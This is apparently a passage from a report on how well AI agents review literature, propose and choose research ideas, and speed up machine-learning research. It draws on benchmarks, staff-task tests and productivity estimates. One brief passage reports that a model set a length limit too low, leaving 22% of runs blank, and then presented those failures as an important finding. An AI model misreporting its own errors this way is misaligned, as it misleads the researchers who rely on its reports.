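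The best of the 16 agents that Huang and colleagues tested in October 2026 scored 57.04%. Few readers would want a report containing 306 specified facts, so the score isn't as bad as it sounds, but the best current agents still leave out a good deal that is in an encyclopedia. Machine-learning researchers most need to hear about work from the last few months, which is probably harder to cover because no encyclopedia article organizes it.

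Other benchmarks evaluate citations. DeepResearch Bench scores the quality of a report separately from the number and accuracy of its citations, so bad references show up even in a well-written report. *Autonomous Research Agents* concludes that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the cited passage, and to the reliability of the source.

Small errors along that chain add up. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of citations lead to the right passage, 90% of those passages support the claim, and 85% of the supporting results are sound. If the errors are independent, about 73% of the claims have good support at every step (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85). A benchmark that checked only whether citations lead to the right passage would give a score of 95%. The soundness of the results matters most for a question about what works at scale, and no citation check can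 test it.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI gave models the work of its own staff to test whether an employer would accept the results, which benchmarks with checklists can't show. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including short research reports, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

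The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that this doesn't amount to 65% of a job. Epoch AI would have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision. It had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

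The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test. Human researchers make mistakes like that too, but would hopefully investigate why a fifth of the answers were blank. Reading other people's results requires the same suspicion, because a surprising gap between two methods may come from a badly chosen setting.

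Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of benchmark results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six reached the employee standard.

In the October round, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. The November models struggled to pick out the key findings. That is a serious weakness because a researcher who asks for a literature review usually wants to know which two or three results should change the plan. If a report lists forty results accurately but doesn't show which ones are important, the reader still has to do much of the work of sorting them.

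Language models tend to favour their own output when they act as judges. This bias weakens the self-criticism in OpenScholar, where the same model writes the draft and looks for its faults. It also limits how much work a researcher can save by having one agent write a review and another, built on the same model, approve it.

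## From reading papers to proposing and choosing research ideas

A literature review speeds up a research project only if it changes what the researchers do next. In the MiniMax project, reading about earlier kinds of attention helped because the team spotted an untried combination, expected it to work and ran its tests in a sensible order. This required producing ideas, predicting which ones would work and choosing the next experiment, three abilities that AI systems have to different degrees. Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort, so a system can produce thousands of ideas and still have very little of it. Chan and colleagues noted that benchmarks mostly tested software engineering rather than how well models generate and prioritize ideas. Several tests from the second half of 2026 have begun to measure those skills.

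### How a system turns papers into ideas

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford built an idea-generating agent so they could compare its ideas with those of human experts. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent retrieves papers on a topic, writes 4,000 short seed ideas, removes duplicates and ranks the rest in a tournament.

Retrieval shows the model what others have already tried. The duplicate filter is necessary because a model given nearly the same request thousands of times repeats many of its ideas. A program can catch most repeats by computing an embedding for each idea, as a search tool does for passages, and discarding any idea whose embedding is too close to that of one it has already kept. As in a literature search, embeddings can miss small but important differences, so the filter may discard a useful variant.

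To rank the ideas, a language model compares them two at a time. Comparing every pair of 1,000 ideas would take 499,500 comparisons, so the agent uses a Swiss tournament, a format from chess that pairs each idea only with others that have a similar record so far. Ten rounds take 5,000 comparisons, which is enough to separate the top of the list from the middle.

The papers an agent reads and the way it ranks ideas both affect which ideas it ends up with. *rTaste* (2026), which tests early-stage research judgement, cites a finding that agents' ideas tend to stay close to the papers they started from. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding that reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. A model that ranks ideas the way it reviews papers could therefore drop some of the more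 original ones.

### What happened when people carried the ideas out

In the 2024 comparison, 49 researchers in natural language processing contributed ideas, and 79 reviewers scored these and the model's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas significantly more novel. The result attracted attention because many people had thought originality was the skill a language model was least likely to have. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date.

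The reviewers had only read proposals, though. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out a sample of the ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the model. Each participant chose some topics and then received an idea at random from within them. They could change details such as the dataset or the baseline, but had to leave the proposed method alone. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers then scored the results blind. These are the average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after:

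| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, as proposals | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Model ideas, as proposals | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Human ideas, carried out | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| Model ideas, carried out | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The model's lead disappeared on every measure, and human ideas scored higher. If each of the 181 reviews is a separate data point, the human ideas' lead is significant on everything except novelty. But the four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent, and with one data point per idea none of the differences is significant. The much larger fall in the model's scores is significant on all four measures even with only 43 projects, because comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes a lot of the noise. So the study is fairly strong evidence that the model's ideas looked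 better as proposals than they turned out to be, but it only suggests that they were worse than the experts' ideas.

Part of the explanation is that people who review a proposal tend to assume it will work. One reviewer of a model's idea wrote that it would be publishable if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the projects were carried out, reviewers could see whether the experiments had shown them. They also noticed weak baselines, heavy computing requirements and unsuitable metrics, which reviewers had mostly overlooked in the proposals. The model was also worse than the experts at judging what was feasible in three months. It often proposed large studies with human raters, which reviewers found exciting, and in six projects the participants replaced such a study with automatic scoring. Excluding those six projects doesn't change the conclusions.

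The tournament probably contributed too. When an error-prone judge picks the best few of thousands of ideas, it tends to pick ones it overrated, just as the winning bidder at an auction has often overestimated the item's value. The human ideas hadn't gone through such a selection. Generating ten times as many candidates makes this problem worse unless the agent's judgement also improves.

The comparison calls for some caution. People spent longer on the human ideas, about 113 hours against 94 for the model's, although reviewers rated the two sets of projects about equally on code and faithfulness to the original idea. All the ideas were also new ways of prompting language models, which take little computing power to test. A proposal to change how a company trains its models involves different skills and far more computing power. The finding that proposal scores were a poor guide to results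 does carry over. The correlation between the two was weak in most cases, and for the model's ideas, more exciting proposals tended to lead to less exciting projects.

### Predicting which idea will work

If ideas are easy to generate but each takes a hundred hours to test, a good filter is more useful than another thousand ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could be that filter. They took pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper, described each without its results, and asked the model to predict which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, connected it to a paper-search agent, and tested it on 1,585 newer pairs. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training cutoff, and the search agent could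 find only papers from before that date.

The trained system was right 77% of the time. On 45 pairs in natural language processing, Wen and colleagues also took the majority vote of five experts per topic. The experts got 22 right (48.9%) and the system 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the experts' score to 27. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, far less than anyone would spend before committing to a project, and a difference of seven pairs is weak evidence. The experts' failure to beat chance is more striking. They also didn't agree much. The average expert sided with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five guessed at random.

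Wen and colleagues checked whether the system relied on superficial cues. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't mislead it, and unlike the experts, it wasn't easily misled by complicated mathematics. Wen and colleagues also tested it on the unpublished projects from the study by Si and colleagues, where it correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases. This is encouraging because those results could not have leaked, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

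An advantage of this size, even if real, saves a modest amount of work. Suppose a team has two ideas, tries them one after the other and stops once it has tried the better one. If it picks the better idea first with probability *p*, it needs 2 − *p* projects on average. That is 1.5 projects with guessing, about 1.36 with the 64% system and 1.23 with the 77% system. At 103 hours per project, the 77% system saves about 28 of the 155 hours that guessing takes, or 18%. The saving would be larger if the team had to choose among hundreds of mostly useless ideas, as it would with an automated idea generator.

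### Systems that run the whole project

Such a generator is the first stage of what people often call an "AI scientist", a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts a paper. The AI Scientist of 2024 was an early example. In 2025 its successor, AI Scientist-v2, produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers started from 256 candidate papers, picked three by hand because language-model judges were often unreliable, and had one accepted. The system had automated writing papers but not judging their quality, and most of the computing power went to papers that nobody submitted.

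*rTaste* mentions later systems that organize the work differently. One keeps a persistent tree of hypotheses and hands experiments to separate programs, while others divide the work among agents that propose, criticize and rank. According to a study *rTaste* cites, however, a single agent often does as well as a team when both use the same total computation. By April 2026 Anthropic had agents that designed every experiment in an open-ended safety project, though people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

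### Choosing the next experiment

Once a project is under way, researchers use each result to decide what to try next. *TastyBench* describes research taste as a multiplier on computing power, since someone who picks the right experiments learns more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures taste that way, using eight new AI research tasks, such as curating training data or training a small language model. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model then designs the next one. This repeats until the model has used 40 hours on one high-end GPU. The coding agent is always the same, so a model gains no advantage from being better at programming.

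Human experts did the same tasks with the same coding agent. There were 24 of them, with at least two on each task, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline. A model's score is the ratio

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours ÷ model's GPU hours

at a level of performance that both reached. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach it and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because the ratio varied enormously between tasks. One run cost about $282, against $9,123 for an expert.

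The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every three months after that. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored the final results without regard to the computing power used, they found no acceleration. Opus 5.5 reached the best expert's level much sooner, but its final improvement over a naive solution was only 14% larger than the expert's. The faster progress still matters to a company with limited compute for experiments, but it is a smaller achievement than a multiplier of 2.3 may suggest.

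The transcripts help explain this. In the best human runs, the experts measured early how much results varied by chance, and ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. When Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions, it found mostly tuned versions of known recipes and new combinations of published components. None contained a component absent from the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so 40 GPU hours may be too little for real invention, or the tasks may not need it.

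Real research is also messier than these tasks, which all have a quick, reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, so the models had to work out their own measure of progress, and the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison with people is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, an AI lab with no clean score to optimize should expect less than the headline figure.

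Anthropic tested models on the same kind of decision, using its own staff's work. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, from sessions in which researchers had used Claude on open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It gave various models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Suggestions from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

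Because Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong, these figures can't show who has better judgement. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, and each independently picks a good next step 70% of the time. The model would do better in 70% of the moments when the researcher picked a bad step, and in none of the moments when the researcher picked a good one. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models did better in only about 20% of them. Models as good as the researchers could produce a pattern like this, and so could models that are clearly worse. Anthropic acknowledges that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison.

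The rise from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins, is better evidence because both models were tested on the same moments. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge knew where the researcher's choice had led but had to imagine where the model's would have led. The same weakness made the 2024 proposals look so good. TasteVal avoids it by running every experiment, so its evidence of improvement deserves more weight.

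### Choosing the problem

None of these tests measures whether a model can decide which problem is worth solving. This is harder to measure because the results may take years, so researchers tend to rely on expert opinion. In August 2026 Anthropic published the AI Safety Taste Evaluation, or TASTE, in which models choose the better proposal from each of 92 pairs of research proposals that experienced safety researchers had rated. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

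A reader of the LessWrong post *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their ratings, while the models could not. The reply conceded this, and that the researchers' agreement was no better than chance before the discussion. The difference in procedure may therefore explain part of the gap between people and models. Agreement also does not guarantee being right, as the experts in the study by Wen and colleagues showed.

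*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Although the field and data differ, the result resembles the pattern in AI research, where models have improved quickly at pursuing a given goal but there is much less evidence that they can choose a good one.

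### How much of this comes from reading

A model may have learned these abilities in training, but a literature-synthesis tool could add to them by supplying papers. In a rough comparison using 600 test pairs from the study by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without any papers. Summaries of the full texts of papers that the search agent had found raised its score by about 11 points, to 53.0%, but abstracts alone lowered it slightly, to 38.8%. Abstracts rarely report the detailed comparisons that matter here, and they biased the model towards older ideas.

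Training on past outcomes was worth more. It raised GPT-4.1 from about 51% to 77% on the full test set. Other leading models of the time, with the same search agent but without that training, stayed near 50%. (Wen and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the model gave the same answer with the two ideas in reverse order. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, so 50% isn't necessarily pure guesswork.)

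Outcome training can work without search. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on results from public leaderboards. On the test set of Wen and colleagues, it scored 67.5% with no access to papers, compared with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 with retrieval but no outcome training. The smaller model is newer than GPT-4.1's training data, so its own training data may have included some of the test papers, though it scored only 20% before the leaderboard training. Its skill was fairly narrow. On leaderboards outside language processing, such as speech synthesis, it scored 49%, barely above the 46% for GPT-5 with no special training.

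TasteVal also suggests that the model matters more than the reading. Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 could both search the web, yet their multipliers were 0.12 and 2.3. In preliminary tests, the older models o1 and o3 did just as well in a simpler set-up where they only wrote descriptions of experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks so that no solution existed online, which limits how much searching could help. When they made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it searched the literature much more widely and became about 1.4 times as efficient, although the uncertainty range includes no gain. It also started writing down predictions before each experiment, so the gain can't all be credited to the extra reading.

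The literature still matters, because most of the better submissions in TasteVal combined published components, and a model can only combine what it knows. But a leading model has already absorbed most older papers in training, so a search tool mainly adds work from the last few months, details the model remembers badly, and a check on whether someone has already tried the idea. These can be worth having in a field that moves as fast as machine learning, where a sparse-attention team that missed DeepSeek's design might have spent weeks reinventing it.

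Synthesis tools could have a larger effect through the data they produce. To build their training set, Wen and colleagues had a language model extract ideas and results from thousands of papers, much as Elicit does for drug trials. In the first round of checks on the test set, 11% of the sampled examples had the wrong label. An AI company could do the same extraction on its own experiment records, including failed runs, and train a predictor that no outsider could match.

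A researcher who only asks a tool for a report probably gains little in judgement. Most of the improvement since 2025 has come from better models, which AI companies have whether or not anyone builds a literature-review product. A more decisive test would compare the same model with and without a good search tool on the same research problems, including some where recent papers do help.

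## Whether literature review holds back machine-learning progress

Reading tools could speed up machine-learning research by saving researchers time. They could also find results that a team would otherwise have missed. The two effects need separate evidence, because the time saved can't exceed the time researchers already spent reading, while missing a single paper might delay a team by months.

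### The most that faster reading can save

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The rest takes as long as before and soon accounts for most of the running time. By the same reasoning, now known as Amdahl's law, an agent that speeds up literature review can save a researcher at most the time they spend on it each week.

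Let a project take 1 unit of a researcher's time without AI, and let *p* be the share of it that goes to reading. Everything else takes 1 − *p*. If a tool makes reading *s* times as fast, the reading takes *p*/*s* and the whole project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As the tool improves, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1/(1 − *p*). For someone who spends 10% of their time reading, that limit is 1/0.9, or about 11% more output.

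| Share of time spent reading | Gain if reading is twice as fast | Gain if reading is five times as fast | Gain if reading takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| 25% | 14.3% | 25.0% | 33.3% |

A tool that doubles reading speed achieves about half of the possible gain, so further improvements add less and less. The share of time spent reading matters more. Doubling the reading speed of someone who reads for a quarter of the week saves more time than eliminating reading for someone who spends a tenth of the week on it.

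Even this ceiling overstates the gain, because reading time never falls to zero. Somebody still has to read the agent's report and check it. Researchers also do some of their reading while a training run is under way. If the run takes three days and the researcher reads for one of them, a faster literature review doesn't make the result arrive sooner, although it may leave time to start something else. The formula also treats a freed hour as being as productive as any other, but a researcher who is waiting for chips may not have much to do with it.

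Amdahl's law also doesn't account for the possibility that people may read more when reading takes less time. Any benefit from the extra reading would come through better decisions, which the law can't limit.

### How much time goes on reading

In OpenScholar's evaluation, scientists working without language models took an average of 56 minutes to answer each literature question. At that pace, a researcher would have to answer more than four such questions a week to fill a tenth of a 40-hour week, and nearly eleven to fill a quarter. Those rates seem plausible in the first two weeks of a project but less plausible as an average over several months.

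When Owen interviewed eight AI researchers in 2024, six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this was quick compared with carrying out the ideas. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming, and this work remained a core part of the job even for those who had become more senior and managed others. Owen couldn't estimate how much time planning took, because it overlaps with designing experiments and studying other people's work. Reading is therefore one part of an activity that itself took fairly little time. One participant described spending "a bunch of time" at the start of each cycle working out which problem mattered, and some of that was presumably reading.

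Eight people are too few to calculate a share from, and the interviews are largely out of date because coding agents have since taken over much of the engineering. Faster engineering makes reading more important. Suppose that out of 100 hours, a researcher in 2024 spent 60 on engineering, 5 on reading and 35 on everything else. If AI makes the engineering four times as fast, the same work takes 15 + 5 + 35 = 55 hours, and reading rises from 5% of the total to 9%. Eliminating the reading time would now raise output by 10%, compared with 5.3% before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues more generally that the tasks AI automates least will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Reading will be one of them only if reading tools improve more slowly than coding tools.

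A better estimate would need a list of all the tasks AI researchers do and the hours they spend on each. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) supplies a first version of the list. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that divides about 1,000 American occupations into tasks, but its entries for computer scientists are too vague to help much here. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks at leading AI companies, in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The analysing category includes studying outside work and interpreting the company's own experiments.

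Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. At 1, AI is occasionally convenient, for instance for looking something up. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs most of the work, and at 3 it does large parts under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The deep-research agents of late 2026 probably belong at about 3 for reviewing literature, because a person still has to check the citations and work out which findings matter, even though the agents can write an entire report from one request, as a 4 would require.

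Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. They also can't be used directly in Amdahl's formula, because they measure neither time nor speed. A task with a rating of 5 may have taken only ten minutes a month. So the number of automated tasks could rise a lot without much effect on the pace of work, or a single large task could account for most of the speedup. Epoch AI suggests combining the list with surveys about uplift on each task, or with records of what people use AI for.

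OpenAI sorted the tokens from its research organisation's coding agents into Epoch AI's categories. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

This fits the interviews, in which most of the work is engineering, but it probably understates reading. An agent that reads fifty papers and writes a page about them produces much less text than one that rewrites a training program. A researcher may also do literature searches in an ordinary chat window, outside the coding agent. And tokens measure the agents' effort, which could be large on a task that never took people much time. OpenAI's follow-up in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, treats agent usage and researchers' allocation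 of time as separate inputs to research.

Academics use AI very differently. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields, including computer science. Reading and writing together made up over half of the average scientist's messages. This is weak evidence that reading was holding those scientists back, because people also use a tool heavily when it does a task well. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which covers about 207,000 research sessions, found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they describe as hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026).

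Liao and colleagues also found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. These follow-ups take time, which is another reason to prefer the middle columns of the table to the last one.

This evidence suggests that people who train and test models spend closer to 5 or 10% of their time on reading the literature than 25%. A tool that made reading two to five times as fast would make them about 3 to 9% more productive. Theorists, doctoral students and people moving into a new area would probably gain more. A few per cent across the whole field is worth having, but it is much less than AI companies have already gained from coding agents. It would speed up AI progress by at most the same percentage, because people's time is not the only thing in short supply.

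### What researchers miss

Researchers skip some reading because it would take too long. In an early demonstration, Google DeepMind (2024) had its Gemini model search 200,000 papers for the most relevant ones and extract particular data from them, within a day. A person who took one minute to judge each paper's relevance would need over 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, before extracting anything. Most teams would have done without the data instead, so those hours shouldn't be counted as time Gemini saved.

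Too many machine-learning papers are published for researchers to read them all. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025, and spending half an hour on each would take longer than a working year. Researchers instead follow a few subjects, certain authors and their colleagues' recommendations, so they inevitably miss relevant work.

Inadequate literature review most simply slows research by letting teams duplicate published work. Suppose one project in twenty repeats something already published, and a good early search would catch half of these. A laboratory would then avoid 2.5% of its projects, a similar saving to doubling the reading speed of someone who reads for 5% of the week. But cancelling a project also frees the chips it would have used. A team that learns in its first week that another group's version of its attention design failed can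 skip the large training run. Faster reading doesn't free any chips by itself, so avoiding duplication may be more valuable where compute for experiments is scarce.

Some duplicated work is useful, however. If a published result depended on a weak baseline or a lucky random seed, a second team's independent attempt may provide the first reliable evidence. An agent that steered researchers away from every previously tried idea would prevent some useful replication, and would do the most harm where an idea first failed for an incidental reason.

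The economist Benjamin Jones, a lead author of Anthropic's study of scientists, made a deeper version of this argument in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). He argued that each generation of innovators must learn more than the last before it can contribute anything new. People can respond by training for longer or specializing more narrowly, and specialists then need larger teams to cover the same ground. In records of American inventors, Jones found that inventors were getting older at their first invention, becoming more specialized, and working in teams more often. OpenAI (2026) uses the same idea, together with the decline in research productivity, in its case for AI as a scientific collaborator.

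If the burden of knowledge slows research, tools that condense the literature should help by making it easier for researchers to work outside their specialism. How much they help depends on what the burden consists of. A specialist in training data can learn from a two-page summary that block-based sparse attention suits GPUs, but not how to write the GPU routines or notice when a loss curve looks wrong. Machine learning is a young field, and doctoral students regularly produce important work in it, which suggests that the years of preparation are less of an obstacle than in, say, particle physics. Keeping up with new papers is probably a bigger part of the burden than catching up on old ones.

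There is some evidence that AI changes which ideas scientists work on. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring research directions often asked ChatGPT to suggest what to investigate, whereas those developing a specific question usually brought their own and asked for help refining it. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (*AI in Science*, 2026). The scientists reported more insights from across fields, as the burden-of-knowledge argument predicts, but also a shift towards safer questions.

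That tilt is a reason to doubt that more reading always leads to better discoveries. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar pattern in the research record, where scientists who use AI tools have more impact individually while science as a whole concentrates on a narrower range of subjects. The study covers AI tools in general, many of which analyse data rather than read papers, so it is indirect evidence about literature agents. Still, if thousands of researchers ask similar agents what is promising, and the agents favour well-cited papers as OpenScholar does, many of those researchers will get the same answer.

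### Old proofs and old experiments

The clearest case of AI finding published answers that experts had missed comes from mathematics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney ran thousands of GPT-5 queries about problems that the site listed as open. They found published solutions to ten of the problems and significant partial results on eleven more. One of the solutions was in a 1961 paper by Christian Pommerenke.

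GPT-5 gave an impressive demonstration of literature search when it found existing solutions to Erdős problems that people interested in the problems had overlooked for years. Such solutions can be hard to find because a paper from decades ago may use different terms and never mention Erdős. The episode became famous, however, because Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to previously unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", explaining that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

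The site listed about 700 problems as open at the time, so the ten solutions amounted to one or two per cent. Finding them was well worth the computing used, but it doesn't show that most open problems had already been solved in the literature.

Machine learning has probably overlooked answers of this kind to its mathematical questions. In 2018, Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein of Nvidia published a way to calculate softmax, a step in attention that turns scores into proportions, with fewer passes through memory. In 2022, FlashAttention built on that sort of calculation to make attention much faster on GPUs. It computes the same result as ordinary attention, so nobody had to train a large model to check whether it reduced quality. An agent that searched numerical analysis, compiler design and database research might well find similar methods.

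Most claims in machine learning concern what happens when somebody trains a model. A mathematical proof from 1961 is still valid, but a 2016 experiment on a model with ten million parameters provides little evidence about one with a hundred billion. The field's old papers therefore contain plenty of ideas but fewer answers to questions about current models.

The optimizer Muon shows how much can depend on the details of a method. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced Muon in late 2024, using a method from numerical linear algebra that dates back to the 1930s. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues had tried a closely related optimizer in 2022, but it didn't beat a well-tuned standard one. A literature search in 2024 could have found both the old mathematics and the 2022 result, and a cautious researcher might have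 given up after reading about the latter. Jordan's version changed the order of two steps and reduced the computation they required, and it worked. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that, with two further adjustments for large models, Muon needed only about half as much training computation as the usual optimizer.

A perfect reading tool could have found the ideas behind Muon earlier, but finding out whether it worked took experiments at small scale by one group and at large scale by another. One of the researchers Owen interviewed described the same difficulty at the frontier, where people look for training methods that fail on small models but work on large ones. Researchers can wrongly reject such methods after testing them on small models or reading published reports of such tests.

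In machine learning, the closest parallel to the Erdős problems may be questions that colleagues at the same company have already answered. OpenAI's staff report that coding agents are excellent at troubleshooting its internal research systems. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with stuck experiments have seen attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal technical support channel have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which the questions have moved. Much of this help must consist of finding something a colleague already knows. It relieves a bottleneck, but a public literature-review product can't provide the same help because it has no access to the company's internal records.

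### The queue for experiments

If ideas have to wait for testing, a tool that supplies more of them may only make the queue longer. For example, a laboratory that can run 20 trustworthy tests a quarter, of which 10% succeed, makes two improvements a quarter. If its researchers come up with 30 ideas a quarter, the backlog grows by 10. If a literature tool raises the number of ideas to 40, the backlog grows by 20, and the laboratory still makes two improvements.

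The extra ideas help only if researchers can partly predict which will succeed, since they can then choose the best 20 from 40 instead of from 30. Using the literature to judge ideas brings a larger gain. If researchers can rule out enough weak ideas this way to raise the success rate from 10% to 12%, the laboratory makes 2.4 improvements a quarter instead of two, a gain of 20% with the same chips. A researcher who spends a tenth of the week reading would gain less than that even if reading took no time.

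It is uncertain whether reading tools improve judgement that much. In the test by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 predicted results better when given summaries of full papers, but not when given abstracts. A tool that summarises fifty abstracts would therefore probably produce many ideas but very little guidance about which to drop.

The survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggests that backlogs of untested hypotheses have grown in much of science. Scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. If they now do 47 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, their output has risen by about 17%. But nearly half reported a growing backlog, as Gamble (2026) notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, while about a quarter said theirs had shrunk. The scientists also reported spending substantial time checking what AI produced.

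These estimates are self-reported, and the seven hours cover writing, coding and data analysis as well as reading. A backlog can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a cut in funding. Still, one would expect this combination if AI had sped up the early stages of research more than the later ones. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are moving towards physical experiments and validation, and Codreanu told Gamble that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not be very good at yet. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also treats the validation of a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

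A quarter of the scientists saw their backlogs shrink, and there is more reason to expect this of machine-learning researchers than of most others. A chemist may wait months for a laboratory to test a hypothesis, and AI helps less with that step, as Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Machine-learning experiments are computer programs, and the coding agents that write them have become much better in the same period as the agents that read papers, so researchers can both review the literature and build a test faster. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026.

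OpenAI adds that its supply of computing power has grown significantly since 2025, so agents can't be the only cause of the record. Small experiments are also the easiest for coding agents to multiply. The important queue is for larger runs, which show whether an improvement still works at the size of a real product. The five researchers from leading companies in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck even if intellectual labour increased vastly.

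A literature tool is therefore likely to help machine learning most just before an expensive run. Before booking a thousand chips for several days, the team at MiniMax could have asked an agent for every published case in which a similar design did well in small tests and badly in large ones. An hour spent checking the answer would be short compared with the run, and one relevant failure could be enough to change the design. Asking the same agent for ten new kinds of attention to try would probably have helped less, because the team would have had to wait for the results of ten more experiments.

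## What AI companies report about their own use

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how their own researchers use AI. The figures are large and rising quickly, but most of them measure how long agents run, how much text they produce or how much of their code people accept, not how much faster research is going. A few are based on what staff think they have gained. Very few of either company's figures concern reading papers.

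### Agent hours and token bills

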